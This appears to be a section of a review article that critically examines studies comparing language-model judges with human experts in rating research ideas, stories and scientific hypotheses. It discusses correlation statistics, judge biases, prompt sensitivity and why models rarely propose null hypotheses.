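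Shen and colleagues give no correlation between reviewers for comparison, but they report that 57.1 percent of the time, two reviewers of the same proposal agreed on whether its novelty score should be above 5. A yes-or-no version of the scorer agreed with the reviewers' average 63.3 percent of the time, though they note that using the average may slightly favour the model.

A rough calculation can correct for this. If the scores follow a bell curve and 5 is near the middle, agreement of 57.1 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between two reviewers. A single reviewer's scores would then correlate at about 0.3 with the average of two or three others. The scorer's 0.41 is higher, but with 98 proposals its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.56. The scorer was probably no worse at judging novelty than a single reviewer, which is a modest achievement because the reviewers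 agreed so little.

Shen and colleagues also report that the scorer differed from individual reviewers by 1.70 points on average, while reviewers differed from each other by 1.73. This is limited evidence that the scorer can tell better proposals from worse ones, because under the same assumptions, a judge that gave every proposal the average score would differ from individual reviewers by only about 1.4 points.

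The most recent comparison, from December 2026, tests a much stronger model. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a database of condensed findings and open problems from 256,227 AI papers to help models propose research. Six systems, all running on GPT-6 Astra, each proposed one idea in each of 12 fields. To check the model judges, three experts scored these 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them. They rated each idea's contribution, importance, conceptual novelty, novelty relative to the literature, soundness and proposal quality.

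Averaged over these criteria, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges, correlated at 0.43. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another.

Whether that is right depends on how they calculated the 0.59. They describe it only as a correlation with "the human scores", which could mean each expert's scores separately or the average of all three.

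| | If the standard was single experts | If the standard was their average |
|---|---|---|
| One more expert | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.43 | 0.43 |

If the study compared GPT-6 Astra with single experts, the model matched an expert. If it used the experts' average, the model fell somewhat short and would have correlated at only about 0.50 with a single expert. The direct comparison with 0.57 suggests that the study used single experts but doesn't prove it, because Moon and colleagues made the same comparison with an average. The sample is also too small to distinguish between the two readings. A single correlation of 0.59 on 72 ideas has a 95 percent interval of about 0.42 to 0.72, and averaging over six criteria narrows it only somewhat.

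GPT-6 Astra also wrote all the ideas it judged, but a bias toward its own work would raise all the scores together and leave the correlation unchanged. The presentation of the ideas is a bigger concern, because Liu and colleagues removed the systems' names but did not rewrite the ideas into a common format. The experts and the model may have agreed partly because they rated the same layouts higher.

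Liu and colleagues' two main judges also differed in how high they scored. Claude Opus 5.5 gave one set of GPT-6 Astra's ideas an average of 3.26 out of 5 for importance, while GPT-6 Astra gave the same set 4.18, so a fixed cut-off would select very different ideas depending on the judge. Agreement on the 72 ideas also does not guarantee agreement elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite RQ-Bench, a test on which models' and experts' preferences among research questions can differ.

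### What else moves the figure

The spread of quality in the sample has a large effect. If all the ideas are about equally good, even a capable judge will have trouble ranking them as the experts do. Suppose a judge correlates at *r* with experts over a broad range of ideas, and a new sample contains only a fraction *u* of the original spread in the experts' scores. The expected correlation in the new sample is

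u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If *r* is 0.6 and *u* is one half, this comes to 0.35, although the judge is as good as before. A company that has already discarded the obviously weak ideas should therefore expect less agreement on the rest than a study of unfiltered ideas reports. Experts also agree less with each other on filtered ideas, which is another reason to compare the model with people on the same ideas.

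Researchers can also widen the spread of scores, deliberately or not. When Shen and colleagues tested how well a model rated analogies between fields, they paired analogies from the top quarter of its scores with ones from the bottom quarter. People's votes agreed with the model 89 percent of the time on which analogy connected more distant fields, and 76 percent of the time on which was more novel. Those figures would almost certainly have been lower for pairs with similar scores.

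Agreement also depends on the criterion. In the same test, people's votes on how deeply the fields corresponded matched the model's order only 60 percent of the time. But people agreed with each other on depth slightly less than chance would predict, so there was hardly any common judgement for a model to match. Shen and colleagues also had pairs of researchers compare solutions to biomedical problems. The researchers agreed moderately on which of two solutions was more novel (kappa 0.45), but hardly at all on whether the solutions that came from analogies were reasonable (0.16).

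In Liu and colleagues' study, too, the experts agreed least with each other on soundness, or whether the reasoning behind an idea holds up. Every model also agreed least with the experts on this criterion. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts on the other five criteria but not on soundness. Short proposals leave gaps in the argument, and readers probably fill them in differently. When Liu and colleagues had a model work out the same ideas in more detail, the two main judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 for one set of ideas, while contribution scores changed by at most 0.14. The judges' soundness scores therefore partly reflected how completely an idea was described.

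Averaging a judge's scores over repeated runs raises its agreement with experts by reducing the random variation in its scores. The calculation is the same as for averaging experts. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.7 from one run to the next, and a single run's scores correlate at 0.50 with the experts', the average of five runs would correlate with the experts' at 0.57, and more runs could not raise that above 0.60. In Liu and colleagues' study, each judge scored each idea only once, so more runs might raise the figure for GPT-6 Astra slightly, at small cost.

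Access to the literature should help most with novelty, since a judge can't recognise an old idea without knowing the earlier paper. *InnoEval* (2026) describes a judge that gathers relevant knowledge before it assesses an idea from several perspectives. On ideas taken from peer-reviewed papers, it was roughly 5 percent more accurate than the strongest rival method at choosing between two ideas, and its scores correlated highly with people's. The whole system produced that gain, so the result doesn't show how much the added knowledge contributed. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra matched the experts both on conceptual novelty, which judges score without looking anything up, and on novelty relative to the literature, for which they receive related papers.

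Searching for earlier work can also lower a judge's agreement with experts by making its ratings more accurate. A judge that finds an earlier version of an idea will give the idea a low novelty score and disagree with experts who missed that version. Such cases may not be rare, since Gupta and Pruthi's experts confirmed substantial borrowing in about a quarter of the documents they examined. When reviewers rate novelty from memory, agreement with them would understate the accuracy of a judge with perfect search.

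### From GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

The published correlations do not rise steadily from older models to newer ones.

| Judge | Ideas | Human raters | Humans with each other | Judge with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Shaer and colleagues) | 148 design ideas | Three or four experts | "Medium to low" | 0.56, with the average |
| GPT-4.1 (*SCI-IDEA*) | Research ideas | 15 experts | – | 0.02 to 0.17 |
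| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search (Shen and colleagues) | 98 research proposals, novelty only | Specialists | About 0.22, estimated | 0.41, with the average |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Moon and colleagues) | 139 short answers | Two raters | 0.67 to 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.64, with the average |
| GPT-6 Astra (Liu and colleagues) | 72 research ideas | Three experts | 0.57 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 reached 0.56 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra 0.59 in 2026, but it is hard to measure progress from these figures because the studies differed. GPT-4 rated rough classroom ideas, some barely related to the brief, and its scores were averaged over 29 runs. GPT-6 Astra rated proposals that a strong model had already worked on, which probably differed less in quality. GPT-4.1 is more capable than the older GPT-4 but did far worse, so the task and the study's design can matter more than the model.

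The best evidence that stronger models agree more with experts comes from Liu and colleagues' study, which compared five models' ratings of the same 72 ideas with those of the same three experts. Models that produced better ideas also agreed more with the experts, with agreement rising from 0.43 for the weakest model to 0.59 for the strongest. But all five models date from late 2026, so the study compares small and large models from one period rather than old and new ones.

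Tests on Si and colleagues' proposals come closer to a comparison over time. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, showed clear but partial agreement with the reviewers on proposals from the same study. But it could consult papers and rated only novelty, whereas the earlier test used overall quality. It may also have been trained on some of the proposals and reviews, which had been public for some time.

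A better-controlled test would have GPT-4's successors rate the same set of ideas, with the same prompt, access to papers and number of runs, and compare their ratings with unpublished expert scores. If the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57, as in Liu and colleagues' study, no judge could correlate above 0.75 with a single expert. GPT-6 Astra may already be at 0.59, so agreement with experts will soon be a poor way to tell the best judges apart.

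## In what ways do models misjudge ideas?

Two judges can correlate equally well with experts and still make different mistakes. One may err at random, while the other overrates every idea of a certain kind. Averaging over repeated runs cannot remove the second judge's error.

A correlation can hide this sort of bias almost completely. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with experts' scores, both among human ideas and among model ideas, and the experts find the two groups equally good. The judge then adds a bonus of *b* standard deviations to every model-written idea. In a sample that is half human and half model-written, the correlation becomes

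0.60 / √(1 + b² / 4)

If a judge adds a bonus of one standard deviation to its scores for model-written ideas, its correlation with the experts falls only to 0.54. But if the scores follow a bell curve, this judge will prefer a random model idea to a random human one 76 percent of the time, while the experts would prefer each equally often. In a sample of only model-written ideas, such as the 72 that GPT-6 Astra both wrote and judged, the bonus does not change the correlation.

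### Preference for model-written text

Tutone and colleagues looked for this preference in short stories. They took 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models write 20 stories each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, judged the stories, as did 115 volunteers. The volunteers were general readers rather than literary experts, ranging from professors to people with no academic background, and gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. Neither the volunteers nor Llama was told who had written a story.

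| Average score (1 to 5) | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The perfect creativity scores for model stories are weak evidence of a preference, because the judge also gave the human stories 4.90. That gap of 0.10 is about the same as the readers' 0.11. The creativity scores mainly show score inflation, which leaves no room for a larger gap. The novelty scores are better evidence because they had more room to differ, and the judge's gap was 0.70 while the readers' was 0.15. Llama wrote none of the stories, so what Tutone and colleagues call a self-preference must be a preference for something that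 text by different models has in common.

The readers may have shared some of this preference. They rated model stories higher on average for ten of eleven qualities, though only the differences in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail) were statistically clear. Each story received few ratings, so the interval for the readers' creativity gap is wide, from −0.14 to 0.36. Translation may also have hidden some differences between the human and model stories. The stories came in both English and Italian, and nine in ten readers were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read the Italian versions read only Italian written by models.

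Elaboration is also a likely cause of the judge's preference. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and not at all with those for surprise. The readers' creativity ratings correlated with novelty, originality, surprise and value.

Domanti and colleagues tested this explanation on new uses for a shoe or a fork. Students had spoken their answers under a time limit, while ChatGPT-4o had written longer ones. ChatGPT-4o itself and two trained scorers, OCSAI and CLAUS, all gave ChatGPT-4o's answers higher scores. The researchers then cut every answer to its core idea and had the same three systems score the shortened versions. An answer about filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake would become "Portable Zen Garden".

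| Judge | Students, full answer | ChatGPT-4o, full answer | Students, core idea | ChatGPT-4o, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2.72 | 3.49 | 2.41 | 2.06 |
| CLAUS | 3.03 | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| OCSAI | 2.66 | 2.87 | 2.63 | 2.77 |

The students' figures are midpoints between the averages of their more creative and less creative halves. With all students together, ChatGPT-4o's preference reversed, CLAUS's disappeared and OCSAI's shrank by about a third. Detail therefore explains much of the preference, and all of it for two of the three judges. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference reversed, because all three judges now put the more creative half ahead of ChatGPT-4o, although the difference was marginal for OCSAI. But each judge's own scores decided which students were in that half, which gives the students an advantage.

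The judges may still be right to reward detail. The human raters scored only the full answers, so we don't know how they would have rated the core ideas, and a detail can be the original part of an idea. Even so, a simple precaution is to bring ideas to a similar length and level of detail before a model compares them.

Newer judges do not always favour model-written ideas. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, as judges of research ideas. The novel ideas came from ICLR 2026 conference submissions that reviewers had praised for originality. The less novel ones came from submissions whose originality reviewers had disputed, or were written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a single attempt. When rating one idea at a time, four judges did better when the less novel ideas were model-written, and the other two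 did about equally well. But when comparing two ideas directly, judges generally did worse if one was model-written.

These results depend on the assumption that each of the model's ideas was less novel than the human idea paired with it. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were the model's and chose the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong.

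### Questions that only look new

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) argues that models mistake the form of a novel question for novelty. Its test, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out which questions the researchers behind each paper had pursued and put them into words. Since a model worded these human-chosen questions, a general preference for model-written text can't easily explain how judges rate them.

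Six models read the earlier papers that had influenced the authors, looked for gaps, and proposed five questions each. Two model judges scored every question from 0 to 3 on three criteria. One criterion, non-obviousness, is low if any reader of the earlier papers would have proposed the question as the next step. For 50 cases, two experts also compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which.

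| Less obvious question | Authors' | GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |

In one case, the earlier paper described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The later paper's question was how to build AlphaZero's kind of search into the training of language models. GPT-5.5 asked what changes AlphaZero would need to play well under one shogi rule. Both experts chose the later paper's question, and both judges chose GPT-5.5's.

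The table exaggerates the contrast because the experts and the judges made different comparisons. The experts compared questions in pairs, while the judges scored all six, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five questions scored higher than the authors' question. A judge that had no preference and never gave equal scores would put one of the five on top five times out of six, or 83 percent of the time. Ties lower that figure, but Gemini's 82 percent alone is still not evidence of a preference.

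When the judges scored each question separately, both put GPT-5.5 ahead on non-obviousness in 27.2 percent of cases. When they saw all six questions side by side, this rose to 49.1 percent, while GPT-5.5's losses stayed at about 14 percent. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that judges break ties in favour of models, but by the same arithmetic, even random tie-breaking would mostly favour the side with five of the six questions.

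The experts are not a firm standard either. They agreed on 60 percent of the pairs, but chance alone would have produced 49 percent agreement because both usually chose the authors' question. Expert 2's preference for the authors' questions, 28 cases to 19, could be due to chance. Still, neither expert preferred GPT-5.5's questions overall, even though each question was the best of five.

The evidence on narrowness is stronger. The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were small adjustments to the earlier paper. When the researchers asked the judges to rate how closely each question depended on that paper, from 0 to 3, the authors' questions averaged 0.47. GPT-5.5's averaged 1.17, even though only the least dependent of its five counted. The judges could recognise narrow questions but did not reliably rate them as less novel.

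A further test suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro even favored narrow questions. The original instructions required specific questions based on gaps in the supplied papers. Without some of these requirements, Gemini's questions became as broad as the authors', with a dependence score of 0.47 instead of 1.00. Gemini then scored these broader questions lower on originality (1.90 instead of 2.39) and non-obviousness (1.46 instead of 1.81). Both versions had five attempts, so the best-of-five rule doesn't explain the drop.

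The scoring instructions may explain part of it. Under them, the judge was to count a question as original if the supplied papers did not contain it, and a very specific question easily meets this criterion. The broader questions may also have been less novel, since the experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62 and 56 percent of cases.

Sinhahajari and colleagues also report that the judges' verdicts on narrowness match the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness. One judge agreed with Expert 1 on 72 percent of pairs and the other on 76 percent. But Expert 1 and both judges picked the authors' question most of the time, which alone would produce 66 and 71 percent agreement. Agreement with Expert 2 was slightly below chance. A narrowness score can flag weak questions, but these data do not show that it can replace an expert's judgement of a particular question.

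### Is ignoring a brand name a mistake?

Models may also disagree with people because they judge creativity by different standards. Lyu and colleagues asked six models, mostly small ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, how important each of 26 standards people are known to use was to a product's creativity. On average, the models rated 17 of them clearly above the midpoint of a 7-point scale. They rated standards related to novelty highest and a well-known brand lowest, at 1.70. Fashionability and mass-market appeal also scored below 3.

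The researchers then had 293 people write 1,103 ideas for business problems and for saving water. Three trained raters and the six models scored them all. The models' average scores correlated at 0.50 with the raters' average scores, and individual models' correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. The raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.45, so a fourth rater's scores would probably have correlated with the raters' average at about 0.57, not much higher than the best models' scores did.

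Models that recognised more of the human standards also agreed more with the raters. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each recognised 20 standards and had the highest correlations with the raters, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recognised 11 and had one of the two lowest. With only six models, though, some other difference between them could explain both how many standards they recognised and how closely they agreed with the raters.

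In a third study, 1,195 people and the same models rated products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions covered only the product, while others had one extra sentence about its context. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. A sentence about the brand raised people's ratings by 0.29 points and one about fashionability raised them by 0.33, but neither had a noticeable effect on the models' ratings.

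Whether the models were wrong to ignore the brand depends on what the rating is for. The sentence changed nothing about how the product worked. If the question is whether the idea is original, the people made the mistake and the models avoided it, even though a study that used people's ratings as its standard would count this against the models. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the same indifference could be useful in screening research proposals, where an applicant's reputation can distract reviewers. But a company choosing which product to launch has good reason to care about brand and fashion, and a judge that ignores them leaves out relevant evidence. (The people in this experiment were online participants, and experts might have paid less attention to the extra sentence.)

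The models' low rating for feasibility is more worrying, because an idea that cannot work is rarely useful. The rating averaged 3.35, clearly below the midpoint. Lyu and colleagues note that a model's stated standards may differ from those it applies. If the models do apply their stated standards, they will tend to approve ideas that sound radical but are impossible to carry out.

### What the usual remedies achieve

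Defining the scale does not always stop a model from scoring too generously. Tutone and colleagues defined each quality for the model judging the stories, described all five levels, and asked about each quality in a separate conversation so that one score would not influence the next. The model still gave nearly every story top marks for creativity. Their wording may have contributed, because a 5 required "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, which many competent stories could provide. Reserving the top score for the best few stories in a set would have made it harder to earn.

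Graded examples helped GPT-4 in *Evaluating Creative Output With Generative Artificial Intelligence*, but that result does not show how much they would help a current model.

Sternlicht and colleagues made the most systematic measurements. They changed one part of a judge's set-up at a time and recorded how well the judge then separated novel ideas from less novel ones. The table covers single ratings of a mixture of human and model-written ideas. The macro-F1 score averages the judge's performance on novel and less novel ideas, and 100 is perfect. The six judges scored between 64.5 and 88.9 with the standard set-up.

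| Change to the set-up | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the definition of novelty | −5.9 | +8.9 |
| Remove the warning against trivial ideas | −8.2 | +12.7 |
| Add five related papers | −2.0 | +5.2 |
| Reduce reasoning effort | −3.4 | +6.1 |
| Use one run instead of three | −2.7 | +2.0 |
| Put all ideas into a common format | −8.2 | +1.6 |

No remedy helped all six judges, though removing the definition of novelty improved four. A prompt that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

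Giving the judge related papers helped surprisingly little. To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had rated an idea novel because it combined two concepts. After reading papers that presented each concept separately, it called the combination a mixture of existing ingredients. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with just five paper summaries, and cost ten times as much. Because these are different models, the result doesn't show that searching more made the judge worse, only that it didn't make up for the difference between the models.

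Asking which of two ideas is better avoids the problem of generous scores, because a judge can't rank both first. But the verdict then depends strongly on how the question is worded. In one version, GPT-5.4 was told that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and was asked which was which. In another, it was asked which idea was novel, with no mention of reviewers. When one idea was written by a human and the other by a model, switching from the first wording to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so these reversals show errors even without the assumption about the model's ideas.

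Every judge did better on these mixed pairs with the prompt that mentioned reviewers than with the standard prompt, in some cases by more than 20 points. But that prompt stated that exactly one of the two ideas was novel, which someone choosing between two new proposals wouldn't know. Direct comparison was more stable than single ratings when both ideas came from people, but not when one came from a model.

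Mixed panels of judges can cancel errors that are peculiar to one model. Lyu and colleagues' results show how little this may achieve. Their six models had an average correlation of 0.46 with the human raters, and averaging their scores raised it only to 0.50, below the 0.52 of GPT-4.1 mini alone. If *k* judges correlate at *r* with the raters and at *s* with each other, their average should correlate with the raters at

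r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)s)

*s* must be about 0.8 for six judges to go from 0.46 to only 0.50, so the models agreed with each other far more than the human raters did. Even an unlimited number of similar models would have reached only about 0.51. Adding a human rater would probably help more than adding a seventh model, because a person is less likely to share the models' errors.

### Rankings that depend on the judge

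Judging errors matter most when a benchmark uses model judges to decide which model has the best ideas. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a benchmark, LiveIdeaBench. It gives 41 models 1,180 scientific keywords from 22 disciplines, one at a time, and asks for ideas of up to 100 words. At least three judges, drawn at random from a panel of ten models, score each idea for originality, feasibility and clarity.

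Some of the errors do little harm in this benchmark. If the judges overrate all model-written text by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, because it compares only models. The word limit also reduces the advantage of long answers, and Ruan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between an idea's length and its score. They acknowledge that model judges tend to give scores that are too high and too close together, and advise readers to look at the ranking instead. But since the benchmark contains no human ideas, neither the ranking nor the scores can show whether a model's ideas are better than a scientist's.

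If the judges prefer one model's way of writing, that preference would distort the ranking, and scoring more ideas would not correct it. Each model's score has a narrow confidence interval because it rests on nearly 7,000 ideas. The interval measures how much the score would vary with another sample of ideas, not with other judges, so it would be narrow even if all ten judges shared a bias.

This also affects the benchmark's main finding. The models' benchmark scores correlated at only 0.36 with their scores for general ability, and QwQ-32B-preview, which was weak on general tests, did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ruan and colleagues conclude that producing scientific ideas is a skill separate from general ability. But the judges may be rewarding a writing style that has little to do with either skill. Human experts showed encouraging agreement with the judges, especially on originality,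 but they checked only ideas about partial differential equations.

Other benchmarks show how much the choice of judge can matter. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how humans and model judges ranked language models on marketing tasks. When the judges were told to reward surprise, their rank correlation with humans ranged from 0.04, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on consumer insights, to 0.60, for Claude 4 Sonnet on unconventional ideas. These judges are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model in the same family, and found that changing only the judge's prompt reversed or altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's win rate moved by as much as 29 percentage points.

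Many published improvements in idea generation could therefore depend on the wording of a prompt. Developers can check this at little cost by repeating the comparison with several prompts and a judge model from another company. To find out whether the judge favours model-written text, they also need to include human ideas of similar length and have experts rate both kinds without knowing the source.

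## What did thousands of scientists make of models' hypotheses, and did model judges agree with them?

Most of the expert ratings described so far came from small panels, whose members rarely knew every idea's exact subject. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses about questions that scientists had just written papers on, and asked those scientists to rate the hypotheses. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings, then tested model judges against them.

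### From a preprint to five hypotheses

The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, all from after 2023. Biology supplied 68 percent, medicine 20, the social sciences 9 and chemistry 3. Computer science was left out on purpose, because few of its papers test hypotheses and developers often train models on its preprints. Each paper then went through five steps:

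1. OpenAI's o3-mini read the full text and listed the hypotheses at the core of the paper.
2. Knowing these hypotheses, and therefore what to leave out, o3-mini condensed the introduction into some background and an open question, the "puzzle".
3. A program discarded any background or puzzle with a sentence too similar to one of the authors' hypotheses.
4. 26 models received what was left and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The prompt asked for novel, feasible and publishable ideas.
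5. An author of the paper received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible from each other.

One puzzle was why studies disagree about how gut bacteria affect the lifespan of fruit flies. The authors answered that bacteria shorten life on protein-rich diets and extend it on protein-poor ones. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed that bacteria shorten life by speeding up the decay of the gut lining.

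To set the cut-off for step 3, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rephrase 1,000 hypotheses 20 times each. An embedding similarity of 0.82 caught 95 percent of the rephrasings. Two graduate students also read 300 puzzles and looked for hints of the authors' answers. One found no hints in 92 percent of the puzzles, and the other found none in 82 percent. Most of the hints they found were questions that reveal the goal but not the proposed means, such as how to clear tumour cells after chemotherapy.

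Authors had to pass a short test on the criteria. They then scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether an experiment could test it) and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to study it in a new paper. The researchers invited 112,101 scientists. Of these, 6,749 took part and 5,259 (just under 5 percent) gave usable ratings.

The scientists who answered resembled those who didn't in career age, publications, citations and earlier work involving AI. Giving more weight to the kinds of scientists who rarely answered barely changed the results. But the researchers could not check whether the two groups differed in their attitudes to AI, which probably affect both the decision to answer and the ratings. Participants also knew that models had written the hypotheses, and the researchers warned them on the consent page that some might be "intentionally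 weak". The ratings are therefore better for comparing the hypotheses with each other than for deciding how good models are overall.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

A null hypothesis states that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Every statistical test involves one as a formality, but Bao and colleagues counted only those that were real predictions. For example, one group of social scientists expected that changing people's social media feeds for six months would not change their hostility to the opposing party. Such predictions matter because a theory can be wrong about an effect that everyone expects.

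Authors rarely make such predictions, and every model made them even less often. The table shows the share of papers in two samples of 10,000 for which each source proposed at least one null.

| | Preprints | Journal articles from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1.03% | 1.01% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33% | 0.29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.32% | 0.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
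| o3 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| o1 | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The journal articles had no preprint version and were too recent for these models to have learned from, so memory can't explain the gap. A lack of background doesn't explain it either, since giving the models the introduction and the review of related work made no consistent difference. The program that detected nulls can't have mistaken many ordinary hypotheses for nulls, because it flagged only one of o1's 10,000 responses. Its error rate in tests, about five per 1,000, would otherwise be a concern, since nulls occur in only one paper in 100.

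The authors wrote their papers after seeing the results, an advantage that no prompt could give a model. A scientist whose experiment found no effect can write that they expected none. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors drew on preliminary results, and this may account for part of the gap.

They suspect that training data account for much of the rest, because journals prefer positive findings. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true. In its example, 92 percent are presented as successful and 36 percent are true, a gap of 56 points. A model trained on such a literature would predict an effect in almost every case.

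Training models to follow instructions may also make them propose fewer null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues tested three models before and after this training. Two proposed 71 and 91 percent fewer nulls afterwards, but the third proposed 3 percent more. The prompt's request for "publishable" hypotheses could also have reduced the number of nulls, since nulls are hard to publish.

Models can write null hypotheses when asked, and o3-mini wrote 1,000 of them as training examples for the program that detects nulls. Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting would solve the problem, but their evidence is that a prompt barely changed how models *score* ideas. They did not report asking models to consider a null while proposing hypotheses.

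Together, the 26 models also proposed nulls that the authors had not. When the authors proposed a null, at least one model also did so 9.4 percent of the time. When at least one model proposed a null, the authors had done so about 4 percent of the time. Authors proposed nulls in 0.8 percent of all papers, which implies that at least one model proposed a null for roughly 1.9 percent of puzzles. This added coverage took 26 responses per puzzle, and nobody has shown that these nulls were worth testing.

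Bao and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in 38.9 million papers from medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts without a statement of "no effect" had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The timing is consistent with an influence of AI but doesn't prove it, because other things also changed in those years. Polishing by a model is an unlikely cause, because the share of "no effect" statements stayed the same when Claude Opus 5.5 polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

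A simulation illustrates why missing nulls could do harm. If *n* studies ask the same question, their errors correlate at *ρ*, each has random error of size *σ*, and all share a bias *B*, the average squared error of their pooled answer is

B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ) / n

Running more studies shrinks only the last term. If AI makes studies more alike, *ρ* grows, and at *ρ* = 0.2 even a million studies give no more information than five independent ones. Hidden null results add to *B* because the visible studies overstate small effects. In the simulation, they lower a fully automated field's knowledge from 0.76 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect. But the simulation assumes that people hide 75 percent of null results and that AI would hide 85 percent. By its formulas, about three-quarters of the loss would remain if AI hid them only as often as people do.

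### How varied the hypotheses were

Nineteen of the 26 models answered directly, and the other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Hypotheses from the models that answered directly were the most alike when different models worked on the same puzzle, much as in everyday and product tasks. Models from the same company were no more similar than models from different companies.

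To measure the range of each model's hypotheses, the researchers subtracted each puzzle's embedding from the embeddings of its hypotheses, which left a measure of how each hypothesis differed from the puzzle. They then reduced the results to two or three dimensions and calculated their spread. With one reduction method, reasoning models had a spread of 0.15 and the others 0.09. Reasoning models also had a larger spread with two other reduction methods and with an embedding model made for scientific texts.

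The reasoning models' spread did not differ significantly from the authors', and Bao and colleagues call the two indistinguishable. But with only seven reasoning models, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore, for three other findings of "no difference", but they describe none for this one.

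The measure also describes how a model's hypotheses vary across thousands of puzzles. A model could score well and still give nearly the same answer every time someone asks about a particular puzzle, as newer models did with fitness products.

### Which hypotheses scientists would pursue

To find out what made a hypothesis attractive, Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings with that scientist's own average, which removes the effect of generally harsh or generous raters. When a hypothesis scored one point higher on probability, willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists therefore liked novelty, but they cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. This preference for probable hypotheses was stronger in biology and medicine than in the social sciences.

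Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. At equal ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, an increase of 0.1 in embedding similarity to the scientist's own hypotheses went with 0.13 points more willingness. Probability was more strongly associated with willingness than similarity was. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error, which puts them on a common scale, gives about 52 for probability and 11 for similarity. The researchers call similarity the strongest single correlate because its coefficient, 1.28, is the largest, but that coefficient describes a change from no similarity to complete similarity, while the others describe one step on a nine-point scale.

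Authors also rated hypotheses similar to their own as more probable and feasible, but less novel. This may be favouritism, but they had just tested a similar hypothesis, so they also knew that the experiment was possible and often that the prediction had come true.

Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, though they did not rate them significantly lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. Willingness differed by 0.16 points on the seven-point scale between the least and the most cited scientists in a field, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Bao and colleagues read this as a bias against AI. But senior scientists may have fuller research programmes, and because everyone knew the hypotheses came from models, the survey can't show which explanation is right.

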